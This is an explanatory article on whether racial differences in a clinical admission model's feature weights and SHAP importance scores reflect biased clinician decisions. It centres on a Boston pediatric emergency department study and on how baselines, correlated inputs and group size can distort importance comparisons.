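# Whether Group Differences in a Clinical Model's Weights Are Inherited from Human Decisions

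## What does it mean for a model to weight an input differently by group?

A clinical decision-support model estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of admission to hospital, from information in the patient's record. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, in which a general-purpose algorithm finds rules that fit a large file of past cases. The rules can differ from one group of patients to another. For example, *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) found that a model of admissions from a Boston children's emergency department gave the triage score more importance for Black than for white children. Such a difference may be copied from unequal treatment in the past cases or may have nothing to do with treatment, and the importance scores look the same either way.

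### Learning from past records

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested a typical system at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The system predicts which adults will need a bed so that staff can start looking for one earlier. Its inputs, the facts it receives about each patient, include age, race, sex, vital signs, past diagnoses, earlier visits, the main complaint and the text of the triage notes. They also include the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a score from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) that a nurse assigns on arrival in most US emergency departments.

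Each past visit also carries a label, the value the model has to predict. Here the label was whether the visit ended in admission. Nover and colleagues had to choose what counted as an admission, and they included transfers to another facility but not stays under observation in the emergency department.

During training, the algorithm compares the model's predictions with the labels for about 1.8 million visits and repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the errors. The algorithm has no definition of a triage score, only the relationship between scores and admissions in the records. That relationship is strong. The New York hospitals admitted 64.8% of patients with a score of 1, 38.6% of those with a 2, 16.0% with a 3, 1.9% with a 4 and 0.5% with a 5. The pattern is similar at children's hospitals. In *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care*,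 Pérez, Galindo Osorio and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies of admission models and list triage level among the inputs that were commonly most useful for distinguishing admitted from discharged children.

The finished model returns a probability for each new patient, so a hospital that wants a yes or no has to set a threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, the New York model identified 70.8% of admissions, compared with 64.8% for triage nurses making their own forecasts.

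### Decision labels and outcome labels

Admission is a decision label, meaning it records what a clinician did. A model that predicted it perfectly would also predict the clinicians' mistakes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes labels as a "ground truth" that models learn to replicate, but the training process doesn't check whether the labels are correct. Pérez and colleagues limited their review to studies that used physicians' admission decisions as the reference standard, yet they call reliance on clinician judgment problematic because hospitals differ in whom they admit and non-clinical influences enter the decision.

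An outcome label records what happened to the patient, or what the patient needed. In *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) wanted such a label for a warning model they built for wards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. An earlier model had predicted any transfer to intensive care, but they thought transfers partly reflected subjective judgment, staffing and the number of occupied beds. They therefore counted a transfer only if the child died or needed drugs to support the circulation, intubation or new breathing support within the next 12 hours. Of 72,419 ward stays, 816 met this definition.

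Some labels reflect both a patient's outcome and a clinician's decision. Intubation is a sign of grave illness, but a doctor still decides to do it. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which describes a warning score for hospital wards, defines deterioration as death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, so its label combines an outcome with a decision. In practice, it is more useful to ask how much discretion went into a label than which kind it is. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that dataset makers flag any label that individuals generated at their own discretion.

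Outcome labels pose their own difficulty because they often exist only for patients whom a clinician chose to test, treat or admit. The standard name for these is selective labels, as in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). In *Predicting Future Organ Support Needs Using Longitudinal Emergency Department Data*, Chiacchia, Lebold and colleagues (2026) set out to predict organ support or death within 48 hours of admission. Of 148,727 adult visits to their emergency department, 105,978 ended in discharge home, so those patients could not have this label.

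The choice of label also affects the direction of a model's bias. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved for a simple model of biased decision-makers that an algorithm predicting the human decision inherits the bias, while one predicting outcomes among the selected cases can be biased in the opposite direction. Label bias is a mismatch between the recorded label and what it stands for, when that mismatch differs by group.

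### A weight that depends on the group

The weight of an input is how much the model's prediction changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. Weights are easy to see in logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, because it adds up a contribution from each input to predict the log-odds of the outcome. A patient with a 20% chance of admission has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds can take any value, so the sum always corresponds to a valid probability.

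Let *p* be the probability of admission and *U* the urgency of the triage score, counted upwards from 0 for ESI 5 to 4 for ESI 1. Let *G* be 0 for patients in group A and 1 for patients in group B. The model is then

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*U* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃(*U* × *G*)

Each coefficient is a change in log-odds. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* explains that raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. In its example, a coefficient of 0.05 for age means that each additional year multiplies the odds of death by 1.05. In the formula above, *b*₂ shifts the log-odds for every patient in group B by the same amount, whatever their score. The last term, the interaction term, is zero for group A, so one step of urgency adds *b*₁ to the log-odds in group A and *b*₁ + *b*₃ in group B. If *b*₃ is not zero, the triage score has a different weight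 in each group.

In an invented example with *b*₀ = −4, *b*₁ = 1, *b*₂ = −0.8 and *b*₃ = 0.4, each one-step increase in urgency multiplies the odds of admission by about 2.7 in group A and about 4.1 in group B.

| Triage score | Predicted admission, group A | Predicted admission, group B |
|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 50% | 69% |
| ESI 2 | 27% | 35% |
| ESI 3 | 12% | 12% |
| ESI 4 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| ESI 5 | 1.8% | 0.8% |

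In a logistic regression, someone has to write the interaction term into the formula, but a decision tree can find an interaction on its own. A tree sorts patients by a sequence of questions and, in its simplest form, predicts the admission rate of past patients with the same answers. Suppose the first question is whether the patient belongs to group B, and the next, on both branches, is whether the triage score is 1 or 2. The tree might predict 30% for urgent patients and 10% for others in group A, and 40% and 5% in group B. Being urgent then raises the prediction by 20 percentage points in group A and 35 in group B. The tree has no coefficients, but it still weights the triage score differently by group, as the regression did.

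Most current admission models on tabular records use boosted trees. The program builds hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their contributions together. The tree part of the New York model performed best with 1,000 trees, each with up to six questions in a row. Race and triage score were both inputs, so a single tree could include a question about one followed by a question about the other. Even without group as an input, a tree can do something similar with a proxy feature, an input such as home address that carries information about group membership.

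### Weight, importance and the gap in predictions

The table shows that a difference in weight, a difference in importance and a gap in predictions are separate findings, though people often treat them as the same. Group B has the larger weight at every score, but its predictions are higher than group A's only for urgent patients. They are the same at ESI 3 and lower for non-urgent patients. Whether group B as a whole gets higher or lower predictions depends on how many of its patients have each score. Predictions can also differ when the weights are the same. If *b*₃ were zero and *b*₂ stayed at −0.8, the triage score would have the same weight in both groups, but group B would get a lower prediction at every score.

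Feature importance summarizes how much an input contributes to a model's predictions over a set of patients, so it depends on the patients as well as the weight. If nearly everyone in group B had a score of 3, the score would do little to distinguish patients within that group, and a measure of its contribution there could be small despite the large weight.

There is also more than one way to compute importance. Chiacchia and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to the same data and measured importance differently in each: by the size of the coefficients in the regression, the average improvement in fit in the boosted trees, and SHAP values in the neural network. SHAP divides the difference between one patient's prediction and a baseline prediction among the inputs. An input's importance score is the average size of its share over many patients.

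In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023) introduced the term "feature importance disparity" for the difference between an input's importance within a subgroup and its importance over the whole dataset. The same idea applies when comparing two groups with each other. Chang and colleagues treat regression coefficients and average SHAP values as separate measures of importance, and note that the common measures often disagree, so none is definitive. In their experiments, subgroups with large disparities tended to show gaps in standard fairness statistics, but the link was loose. In a model of reoffending, the number of prior offences was far more important for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. Yet the model's accuracy for that subgroup was only about one percentage point lower than for everyone, and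 its false alarm rate was about one point higher. They recommend treating a disparity only as a reason to investigate further.

### Three senses of "reproduces"

The usual worry about such models is that they reproduce human bias, and the word covers several claims that need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model inherits a group difference by repeating the gap in outputs. If doctors admitted 25% of one group and 12% of another, the model's average predictions for the two groups are about 25% and 12%. This is nearly automatic, because an ordinary logistic regression with a group term matches each group's admission rate in the training data exactly, with or without an interaction term. A model can therefore reproduce the whole disparity without weighting any input differently by group.

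A stronger claim is that the model reproduces the reasons behind the gap. Suppose doctors admit fewer children from group B because they discount what those families report about pain. A model that has no pain score among its inputs can still match the admission rates without reproducing that reason, by lowering every prediction for group B or by relying on home address. Evidence about weights bears mainly on this stronger claim, and only indirectly, since a model may match the doctors' decisions by a method that no doctor used.

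The model may also enlarge the gap. Suppose that among patients whose records are identical apart from group, doctors admitted 32% of those in group A and 28% of those in group B. A model that fits perfectly returns 0.32 and 0.28. If the hospital reserves beds for patients who score above 0.30, it reserves one for all of these patients in group A and none in group B, so the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 100.

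Developers can miss that a model has enlarged a group difference if they test it against the same labels they trained it on. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, trained models to predict high income from census records, then tested them against the recorded labels and against simulated labels that counted more women as high earners. As the training set grew, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but widened when measured against the simulated ones.

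### Four explanations of a disparity

A difference in importance scores between groups could have four explanations. In one, the model applies the same rule to everybody, and the difference is a measurement artefact that comes from how the score works or from the mix of patients in each group. In the other three, the weight itself differs between groups.

A recording difference arises when an input is measured or recorded less accurately for one group. The best-known medical case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites a systematic racial bias in the oxygen levels these devices record. A noisier reading carries less information about the patient, so a model fitted to accurate labels will usually give it less weight.

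An intrinsic difference would remain even if the input and the patient's need were both recorded perfectly. Chang and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which bright students are steered towards mathematics in a minority group and towards finance in the majority. Studying finance is then a good sign of ability in the majority but a poor one in the minority, so a model that used a single weight for both groups would perform badly for the minority. As this example shows, an intrinsic difference can have a social cause rather than a biological one.

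The explanation that raises concern about bias is that the model inherited the difference in weight from the human decisions used as labels, and that those decisions treated the groups differently for reasons unrelated to need. If doctors admit a child from group A with a middling score when the parents seem anxious, but admit a child from group B only when the score is urgent, the admissions data will show a steeper effect of the score in group B. A model trained on those admissions will learn the steeper effect.

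More than one of these can hold at once, and the triage score makes that likely because it is both a model input and a human decision. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* notes that the ESI rests partly on predicted use of resources and on the nurse's clinical judgment. Suppose nurses give sick children in group B less urgent scores than they should. This upstream disparity, in a decision made before the one the model predicts, reaches the model as a recording difference, because a 3 in group B stands for a sicker child, on average, than a 3 in group A. Suppose also that doctors admit fewer children from group B at any given score and level of need. This downstream disparity reaches the model through the label. The two disparities can push the weight in opposite directions, so equal weights for both groups do not show that either decision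 was fair.

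## What did the Boston emergency department study find?

Coggan and colleagues found that doctors at a Boston children's hospital admitted Black and Hispanic children less often than white children with similar records. The model that gave the triage score more importance for Black children was trained on those decisions. The paper, published in the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing's *PSB 2026 Online Proceedings*, covers 339,400 emergency visits by 179,944 patients from 2019 through 2024.

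Overall, 17.9% of visits ended in admission. The rate was 25.5% for white children, 12.5% for Black children and 12.2% for Hispanic children. ("White" and "Black" here mean non-Hispanic, as in the paper.) These rates are not adjusted for how ill the children were, so most of the analysis compares children with similar records.

### Matching similar visits

The researchers compared two groups at a time using propensity-score matching. To compare Black and white children, they used logistic regression to estimate each visit's propensity score, which is the probability that the visit came from a Black child given the rest of the record. Because about 300 variables were available, they used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of the least useful variables to zero. They then paired each Black child's visit with the white child's visit that had the closest score, and left out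 visits with no close match.

Ideally, the two visits in a pair would be identical in everything but race, but such pairs are rare. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?*, the researchers' own summary, explains that matching on the score instead produces two groups with roughly the same mix of characteristics. Two children in a pair can still differ a good deal. The researchers compared the groups on every variable and found them well balanced in all the overall comparisons except one, which involved only a few hundred visits.

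Each comparison produces an odds ratio, which is the number of pairs in which doctors admitted only the Black child divided by the number in which they admitted only the white child. Pairs in which doctors admitted both children or neither don't affect the ratio. A ratio of 1 means no difference. As a rough guide, if doctors admit 20% of white children, a ratio of 0.77 corresponds to admitting about 16% of similar Black children.

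The researchers calculated the ratio at three levels of adjustment. The unadjusted version pairs visits at random. Partial adjustment matches visits on the patient's background, including age, language, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation, distance from the hospital and past diagnoses. Full adjustment adds the details of the visit: the main complaint, the triage score, vital signs, current diagnoses, how and when the child arrived, and how crowded the department was.

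| Odds of admission compared with white children | Unadjusted | Partial adjustment | Full adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| Hispanic children | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.80 (0.76–0.83) |
| Asian children | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.95 (0.88–1.01) |

Much of the raw gap is therefore associated with recorded differences between the children, but a substantial part remains for Black and Hispanic children. Allowing looser matches barely changed the results. Girls and boys had nearly equal odds of admission after full adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.97.

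The ratio of 0.77 leaves out any part of the gap that arose when nurses scored Black children as less urgent, because full adjustment includes the triage score. It also describes only the 24,867 visits by Black children that had a close white counterpart, about half of the total. The study counted a diagnosis as current if it was recorded within a day of the visit, so some of these diagnoses may come from the ward after admission. Matching on those could hide part of a real gap.

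The gap varied widely between patient groups. The ratio was 0.78 for Black children with a normal heart rate, but 0.94 for those whose heart rate was far from normal for their age, which is not clearly different from 1. Coggan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that subjective judgement matters most in borderline cases, where doctors have more discretion. The ratio was 0.68 among children with public insurance and 0.96 among those with private insurance.

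The differences by distance are harder to explain by discretion. Black children had 1.40 times the odds of admission of similar white children among the quarter of visits from closest to the hospital, but 0.70 times the odds among the quarter from furthest away. A bias that affected all Black children equally wouldn't produce that reversal. Among families who travel a long way, white families may be more likely to bring children with complicated illnesses that the record describes poorly. If so, part of the gap would be a difference in need.

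### Triage scores and admission at the same score

Coggan and colleagues looked for disparities in triage scores and in later admissions among children with the same score. For the triage comparison, they matched only on information a triage nurse could have had, such as the complaint and the first set of vital signs. They included insurance and neighbourhood because a nurse might know or guess them.

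| Triage score | Odds of receiving this score, Black vs white | Odds of admission at this score, Black vs white | Odds of admission at this score, Hispanic vs white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) | 0.61 (0.31–1.15) | 0.96 (0.53–1.73) |
| ESI 2 | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.86 (0.80–0.93) | 0.83 (0.78–0.89) |
| ESI 3 | 0.67 (0.65–0.70) | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) |
| ESI 4 | 2.21 (2.11–2.30) | 0.50 (0.35–0.71) | 0.64 (0.46–0.89) |

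Nurses gave Black children fewer ESI scores of 2 and 3 than similar white children, and far more 4s. The pattern was similar for Hispanic children, with a ratio of 2.03 for a score of 4. The study found no clear difference at ESI 1. The researchers left out ESI 5 because it had too few visits.

How nurses assign scores affects what this disparity means. According to the *Emergency Severity Index Handbook*, a 1 is for patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention, and a 2 is for those at high risk, newly confused or in severe pain or distress. The nurse scores everyone else by how many types of resource, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous drugs, they will probably need. A 3 means several, a 4 means one and a 5 means none.

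The choice between a 3 and a 4 therefore depends partly on what the nurse expects colleagues to order. In Boston, doctors gave intravenous drugs less often to Black children than to matched white children (odds ratio 0.76). A nurse who correctly expected this would tend to give Black children less urgent scores, even without misjudging how ill they were. Nurses can also misjudge how ill a child is, and the handbook warns that racial bias can lead them to ignore critical cues. The Boston figures aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

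Among children given an ESI score of 2, 3 or 4 at triage, doctors were less likely to admit Black and Hispanic children than matched white children with the same score. The gap was wider at the less urgent scores.

### The admission model

The researchers trained a boosted-tree model to predict admission throughout a child's stay. They took a snapshot of each visit at arrival, every 60 minutes after that (Cava Lab's summary gives 30), and at departure. Each snapshot contains what the department knew by then, including orders for imaging, the 50 most common drugs and the latest results of the 50 most common laboratory tests. The inputs also included race and the triage score, which the researchers treated as known from arrival because they couldn't reliably determine when triage took place.

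A long visit produces more snapshots than a short one, so the researchers weighted the snapshots to make every visit count equally. They trained the model on earlier visits and tested it on later ones, from about May 2023 to May 2024. This resembles real use, in which a hospital applies a model to patients who arrive after it was built. They also divided the visits before taking snapshots, so no visit could appear in both the training and test data.

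The model had an AUROC of 0.921 using only the snapshots from arrival. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen admitted patient than to a randomly chosen discharged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC rose to 0.928 after one hour and 0.970 at the end of the visit. These figures measure agreement with the doctors' decisions, including any mistaken ones.

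The researchers calculated SHAP values for 1,000 randomly chosen test snapshots to see which inputs mattered. The model relied most on the triage score, fever, time since arrival and distance travelled to the hospital. Race was not among the 24 most important inputs. The model could still have treated the groups differently, since a tree can combine race with another input, and distance may act as a proxy feature.

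The researchers then averaged the importance of selected inputs separately for Black, Hispanic and white children. The triage score entered the model as a set of yes-or-no inputs, one for each score, so the comparison has more than one result:

- A non-urgent score lowered the prediction more for Black and Hispanic children than for white children.
- An emergent score, meaning a 2, raised the prediction more for white children.
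- Oxygen saturation and the length of the visit so far were more important for Black than for white children.

The paper's abstract reduces the first two results to the single statement that the triage score was more important for Black children. Coggan and colleagues conclude that "models trained on biased data will apply those biases to future cohorts".

These averages come from a small sample. If the 1,000 snapshots had the same racial mix as the visits, only about 150 came from Black children. The averages also depend on how many children in each group have each score.

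### Did the doctors' decisions have the same pattern?

If the model learned its weights from the doctors, the admissions should show the same pattern. One way to check is to take the natural logarithm of each downstream odds ratio, which gives the gap between the groups in log-odds. The SHAP values in the paper run from about −4 to 3, so they can't be probabilities and are presumably in log-odds too.

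| | ESI 2 | ESI 3 | ESI 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in log-odds, Black vs white | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.69 |
| Gap in log-odds, Hispanic vs white | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Admission rate, all children | 41.2% | 15.4% | 0.94% |
| Rate for Black children if the white rate equalled the line above | 37.6% | 10.9% | 0.47% |

The gap grows as the score becomes less urgent, so the log-odds of admission fell more steeply for Black children than for white children. If doctors had given the score the same weight in both groups, the gap would be about the same at every score. In the regression formula from the previous section, the gap at a given score is *b*₂ + *b*₃*U*. A straight line fitted to the three gaps for Black children gives a *b*₃ of about 0.27. Each step up in urgency therefore multiplied the odds of admission by a factor about 1.3 times as large for Black children as for white children.

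This agrees with both of the model's triage score results. At ESI 2, Black children had slightly lower odds of admission than white children, and the model gave them a smaller increase for that score. At ESI 4, their odds were much lower, and the model gave them a larger reduction. The model could have learned both differences from the admissions it was trained on.

The calculation is rough because each ratio comes from a separately matched sample. The children compared at ESI 2 differ from those compared at ESI 4 in their complaints and much else, so some of the change in the gap could come from these differences rather than from the score.

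Admissions at ESI 4 are also rare. The ratio there comes from 6,055 visits by Black children, of which only about 57 would have ended in admission at the department's average rate. The gap widens by 0.25 between ESI 2 and ESI 3. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that change is about 0.14 to 0.36, which makes it hard to attribute to chance. The gap widens by another 0.29 between ESI 3 and ESI 4, but this could be chance, because the interval calculated the same way is about −0.07 to 0.65. The gap at ESI 1 is −0.49, which doesn't fit the trend, but it comes from only 97 matched visits by Black children and its interval includes zero.

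The steeper fall also appears only in log-odds. In the last line of the table, the admission rate drops between ESI 2 and ESI 4 by about 37 percentage points for Black children and about 40 for white children. Measured in percentage points, the score has a slightly smaller effect for Black children.

### How nurses assigned scores and how doctors acted on them

According to the abstract, the difference in importance reflects disparities in how nurses assigned triage scores, but the calculation suggests it reflects how doctors then used those scores.

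If nurses had given some Black children a 4 instead of a 3, and doctors had then admitted every child according to need, the odds ratio at ESI 4 would be above 1, because the Black children with that score would be sicker. But the actual ratio was 0.50. Matching on vital signs and diagnoses would remove some of the difference in sickness, but it wouldn't push the ratio below 1. Under-triage alone therefore can't explain the pattern. Either doctors responded differently to the same score, or the white children were sicker in ways that the records don't show.

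The abstract could still be right about importance, as distinct from weight. Black children received a score of 4 more often, which alone could raise that score's average contribution among them. The paper reports only group averages, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the mix of scores and how much from the model handling children with the same score differently.

### What the study leaves open

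All of these results concern decision labels, and the researchers trained no model on patient outcomes, such as whether a child deteriorated after going home. Without that comparison, a lower admission rate for Black children could mean that doctors sent home some who needed admission, or that they admitted some white children who didn't need it. It could also reflect a difference in need that the matching missed. The conclusion that the model will reproduce bias assumes that the decisions were biased, and the study provides only indirect evidence of that.

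The data also don't identify the nurses and doctors. If Black children more often saw doctors who admit few patients of any race, there would be a racial gap in admissions even if no doctor treated the groups differently. Training individual doctors to recognize bias, which Coggan and colleagues suggest, would do little to close such a gap. The researchers also had no record of how many beds were free, and they studied only one children's hospital.

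A companion study of adults suggests that the disparities extend beyond that hospital. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, used similar methods on 389,835 visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Boston, from 2011 to 2019. Black adults had lower odds than matched white adults of receiving an urgent score of 1 or 2 (odds ratio 0.76). They also had lower odds of admission after adjustment for the score they received (odds ratio 0.74). For Hispanic adults, the ratios were 0.79 and 0.68.

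The adjustment for the adult admission figures is weaker because the hospital's data included insurance and language only for admitted patients. Coggan and colleagues therefore couldn't match on either when comparing admission rates. This may matter a good deal, because the gap among children was concentrated in those with public insurance. The adult study also didn't train a model, and it gives one admission ratio for all triage scores together. It supports the existence of both disparities, but it can't show whether the admission gap widens at less urgent scores, as it did among the children.

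## Can importance differ when the model treats both groups alike?

Importance scores can differ between groups even when a model applies the same rule to every patient, because the scores also depend on which patients researchers average over and what they compare those patients with. Either factor could contribute to a result like the one from Boston, where the triage score's average SHAP values differed by race.

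### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one patient's prediction and the baseline prediction. Imagine revealing the patient's inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the prediction when its turn comes. Because that change can depend on what is already known, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

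φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs without input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate *v*(*S*). Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the researcher has to choose replacement values, usually from other patients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls a Shapley value "underdetermined" if the researcher doesn't report this choice.

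For a linear model, the usual version of SHAP reduces to something much simpler, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows:

contribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

The same formula applies to logistic regression if the contributions are in log-odds.

### One weight, two importance scores

Suppose a model gives a non-urgent triage score a weight of −2 for everyone. Groups A and B are the same size, and 40% of patients in group A and 20% in group B receive a non-urgent score. The input is 1 for a non-urgent score and 0 otherwise, so its average across all patients is 0.3. In both groups, a patient with a non-urgent score therefore gets a SHAP value of −2 × (1 − 0.3) = −1.4, and any other patient gets −2 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.6.

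Researchers usually measure importance by ignoring the signs and taking the average:

- Group A: 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.92
- Group B: 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.76

The score looks about a fifth more important for group A only because more of that group's patients have the value further from the average.

The simplest check is to compare SHAP values among patients with the same input value. Here a non-urgent score contributes −1.4 in both groups. Another check is to reweight the patients so that both groups have the same mix of scores. If non-urgent patients count for 30% of each group, the importance is 0.84 in both.

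In a more complicated model, a triage score's contribution can also depend on the patient's age, heart rate and other inputs, so it is better to compare patients who are alike on those too. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) apply this idea in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, where they call explanations fair if people with the same task-relevant inputs have the same distribution of explanations in every group.

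Comparing SHAP values at the same input value can understate a real difference in weight. Suppose the weight is −2 in group A and −3 in group B, and the model receives group as an input. SHAP splits the credit for an interaction between the inputs involved, so part of the difference goes to the group input. The gap in SHAP values between non-urgent and other patients is then 2.25 in group A and 2.75 in group B, a difference of 0.5 when the true difference is 1. A more direct test is to change only the triage score in a patient's record and run the model again, which recovers the full weights of −2 and −3.

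### Differences in the patients themselves

A diabetes study shows how strongly group averages can reflect patients' circumstances. *Explainable machine learning for health disparities* (Kambara, Chukka and colleagues, 2025) used 22 risk factors to predict type 2 diabetes among volunteers in All of Us, a large US research programme, and averaged the SHAP values separately for white, Black and Hispanic participants. The table shows results from the study's random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

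| Average contribution to predicted risk, in percentage points | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.2 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Education | −0.7 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Waist circumference | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.4 |

These averages are signed. In a linear model, a group's signed average is the weight multiplied by the group's average input minus the overall average input. In the triage example, it is −0.20 for group A and +0.20 for group B, even though both groups share the same weight. A random forest isn't linear, but Kambara and colleagues found that the SHAP values tended to follow differences in the inputs. For example, White participants had higher incomes on average, and Hispanic participants were younger and had more negative SHAP values for age.

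The figures therefore don't show that the model treated a given income differently by race. To test that, the researchers would have to compare participants of different races who have the same income. The figures also don't show that raising someone's income would prevent diabetes, since SHAP describes the model's predictions and not the causes of disease.

The ranking of inputs depends on whether the average includes the signs. Waist circumference and age were the most important inputs for every group when the researchers ignored the signs, but income had the largest signed average. Large and small waists push predictions in opposite directions, so much of their effect cancels out in a group's signed average.

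### The choice of baseline

SHAP values also change with the baseline population, which supplies the average that each patient is compared with. In the triage example, the weight stays at −2 throughout, but the importance scores vary a good deal:

| Baseline population | Importance in group A | Importance in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups together (30% non-urgent) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Each patient's own group (40% or 20%) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
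| Patients at a walk-in clinic (70% non-urgent) | 1.08 | 1.24 |

Using each group as its own baseline doubles the gap. Using the clinic's patients as the baseline reverses it, because urgent scores are then the unusual ones and group B has more of them.

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex mattered most when they compared him with the general population. When they compared him only with other older men, sex made no difference and age mattered less, but physical activity mattered much more because he was active for his age. Neither explanation is wrong, because each describes how he differs from a different group.

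Some fairness measures deliberately vary the baseline. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) describes one that keeps a person's inputs fixed and explains the prediction against each group's typical profile in turn. It treats large differences between the explanations as a sign of group-dependent reasoning. But a linear model that uses the same weights for every group can also produce such differences, because the groups' typical profiles differ.

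Researchers comparing groups should therefore use the same baseline for both, report it, and repeat the calculation with another plausible one. They should also report whether SHAP is dividing log-odds or probabilities. A drop of 1 in log-odds lowers a prediction from 50% to 27%, but from 5% to only 1.9%. So if SHAP divides probabilities, an input with the same log-odds weight in both groups will tend to look more important in the group whose predictions are closer to 50%.

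### Inputs that overlap

Many clinical inputs carry similar information. A child with a fever often has a fast heart rate, and both make an urgent triage score more likely. The two common ways to fill in missing inputs when calculating SHAP values handle this overlap differently.

Interventional SHAP takes the missing values from baseline patients regardless of the known values. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, takes them from patients who resemble this one on the known inputs. For example, if the child has a fever, it fills in heart rates typical of children with fevers.

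In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared conditional and interventional SHAP on a linear model with three inputs, which had weights of 1, 2 and 3. Each input was one unit above its average. When the inputs were independent, both methods gave them credits of 1, 2 and 3. When the second and third inputs were correlated, conditional SHAP moved their credits closer together, and for a nearly perfect correlation the formula gives about 2.5 each. Interventional SHAP kept their credits at 2 and 3.

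The researchers also predicted five-year mortality in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model, so interventional SHAP assigned it no importance. Conditional SHAP assigned it some because it is correlated with inputs the model did use.

The same thing can happen with race. Suppose the model in the triage example receives group as an input but ignores it. Under conditional SHAP, group still gets some credit because it helps predict the triage score. A non-urgent score then contributes −1.3 in group A and −1.5 in group B. Comparing patients with the same score would therefore wrongly suggest that the model treats the groups differently. Chen and colleagues recommend interventional SHAP when the aim is to explain a particular model, and it is the better choice for this check.

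Interventional SHAP can create implausible patients, such as a child with the most urgent triage score and entirely normal vital signs. Few such patients appear in the training data, so the model's predictions for them may be unreliable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious problem, but notes that the conditional version requires an additional model of how the inputs are related.

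Combining overlapping inputs can reduce the problem, and *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends it for cancer records. A hospital could add the SHAP values for the triage score and the vital signs. If the patient groups' values differ for each input but not for the total, the model may be getting the same information from different inputs in each group.

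Adding values together also helps when a model splits one measurement into several inputs, as the Boston model did with the triage score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that how developers divide a variable such as age into bands can change its importance, and that someone could choose the bands to raise or lower its rank.

### Small groups

An average over few patients is imprecise. With 30 patients in each group, the gap of 0.16 in the triage example would have a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily disappear in another sample.

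Group size can also affect the weights themselves. Most algorithms use regularisation, a penalty on large or complicated effects that discourages the model from fitting noise. Suppose a developer fits a separate model for each group, and the penalty acts like 50 extra patients for whom the triage score made no difference. A true weight of −2 would be estimated at about −1.9 in a group of 1,000 patients, but at −1.0 in a group of 50. The models would weight the score differently because of group size, not because of the doctors' decisions or the patients' needs.

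In a single model for both groups, regularisation often has the opposite effect and hides a real difference between them. The model needs an extra term, or an extra split in a tree, to give the smaller group its own weight. If that group has too few patients to justify the penalty for adding one, it gets the larger group's weight.

To check for either problem, developers can refit the model with a weaker penalty, or with a random sample of the larger group that matches the smaller one in size. They can also use bootstrapping, drawing many new datasets at random from the original, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, researchers retrained a model for patients with diabetes on 100 such datasets and counted how often each input remained in the top ten.

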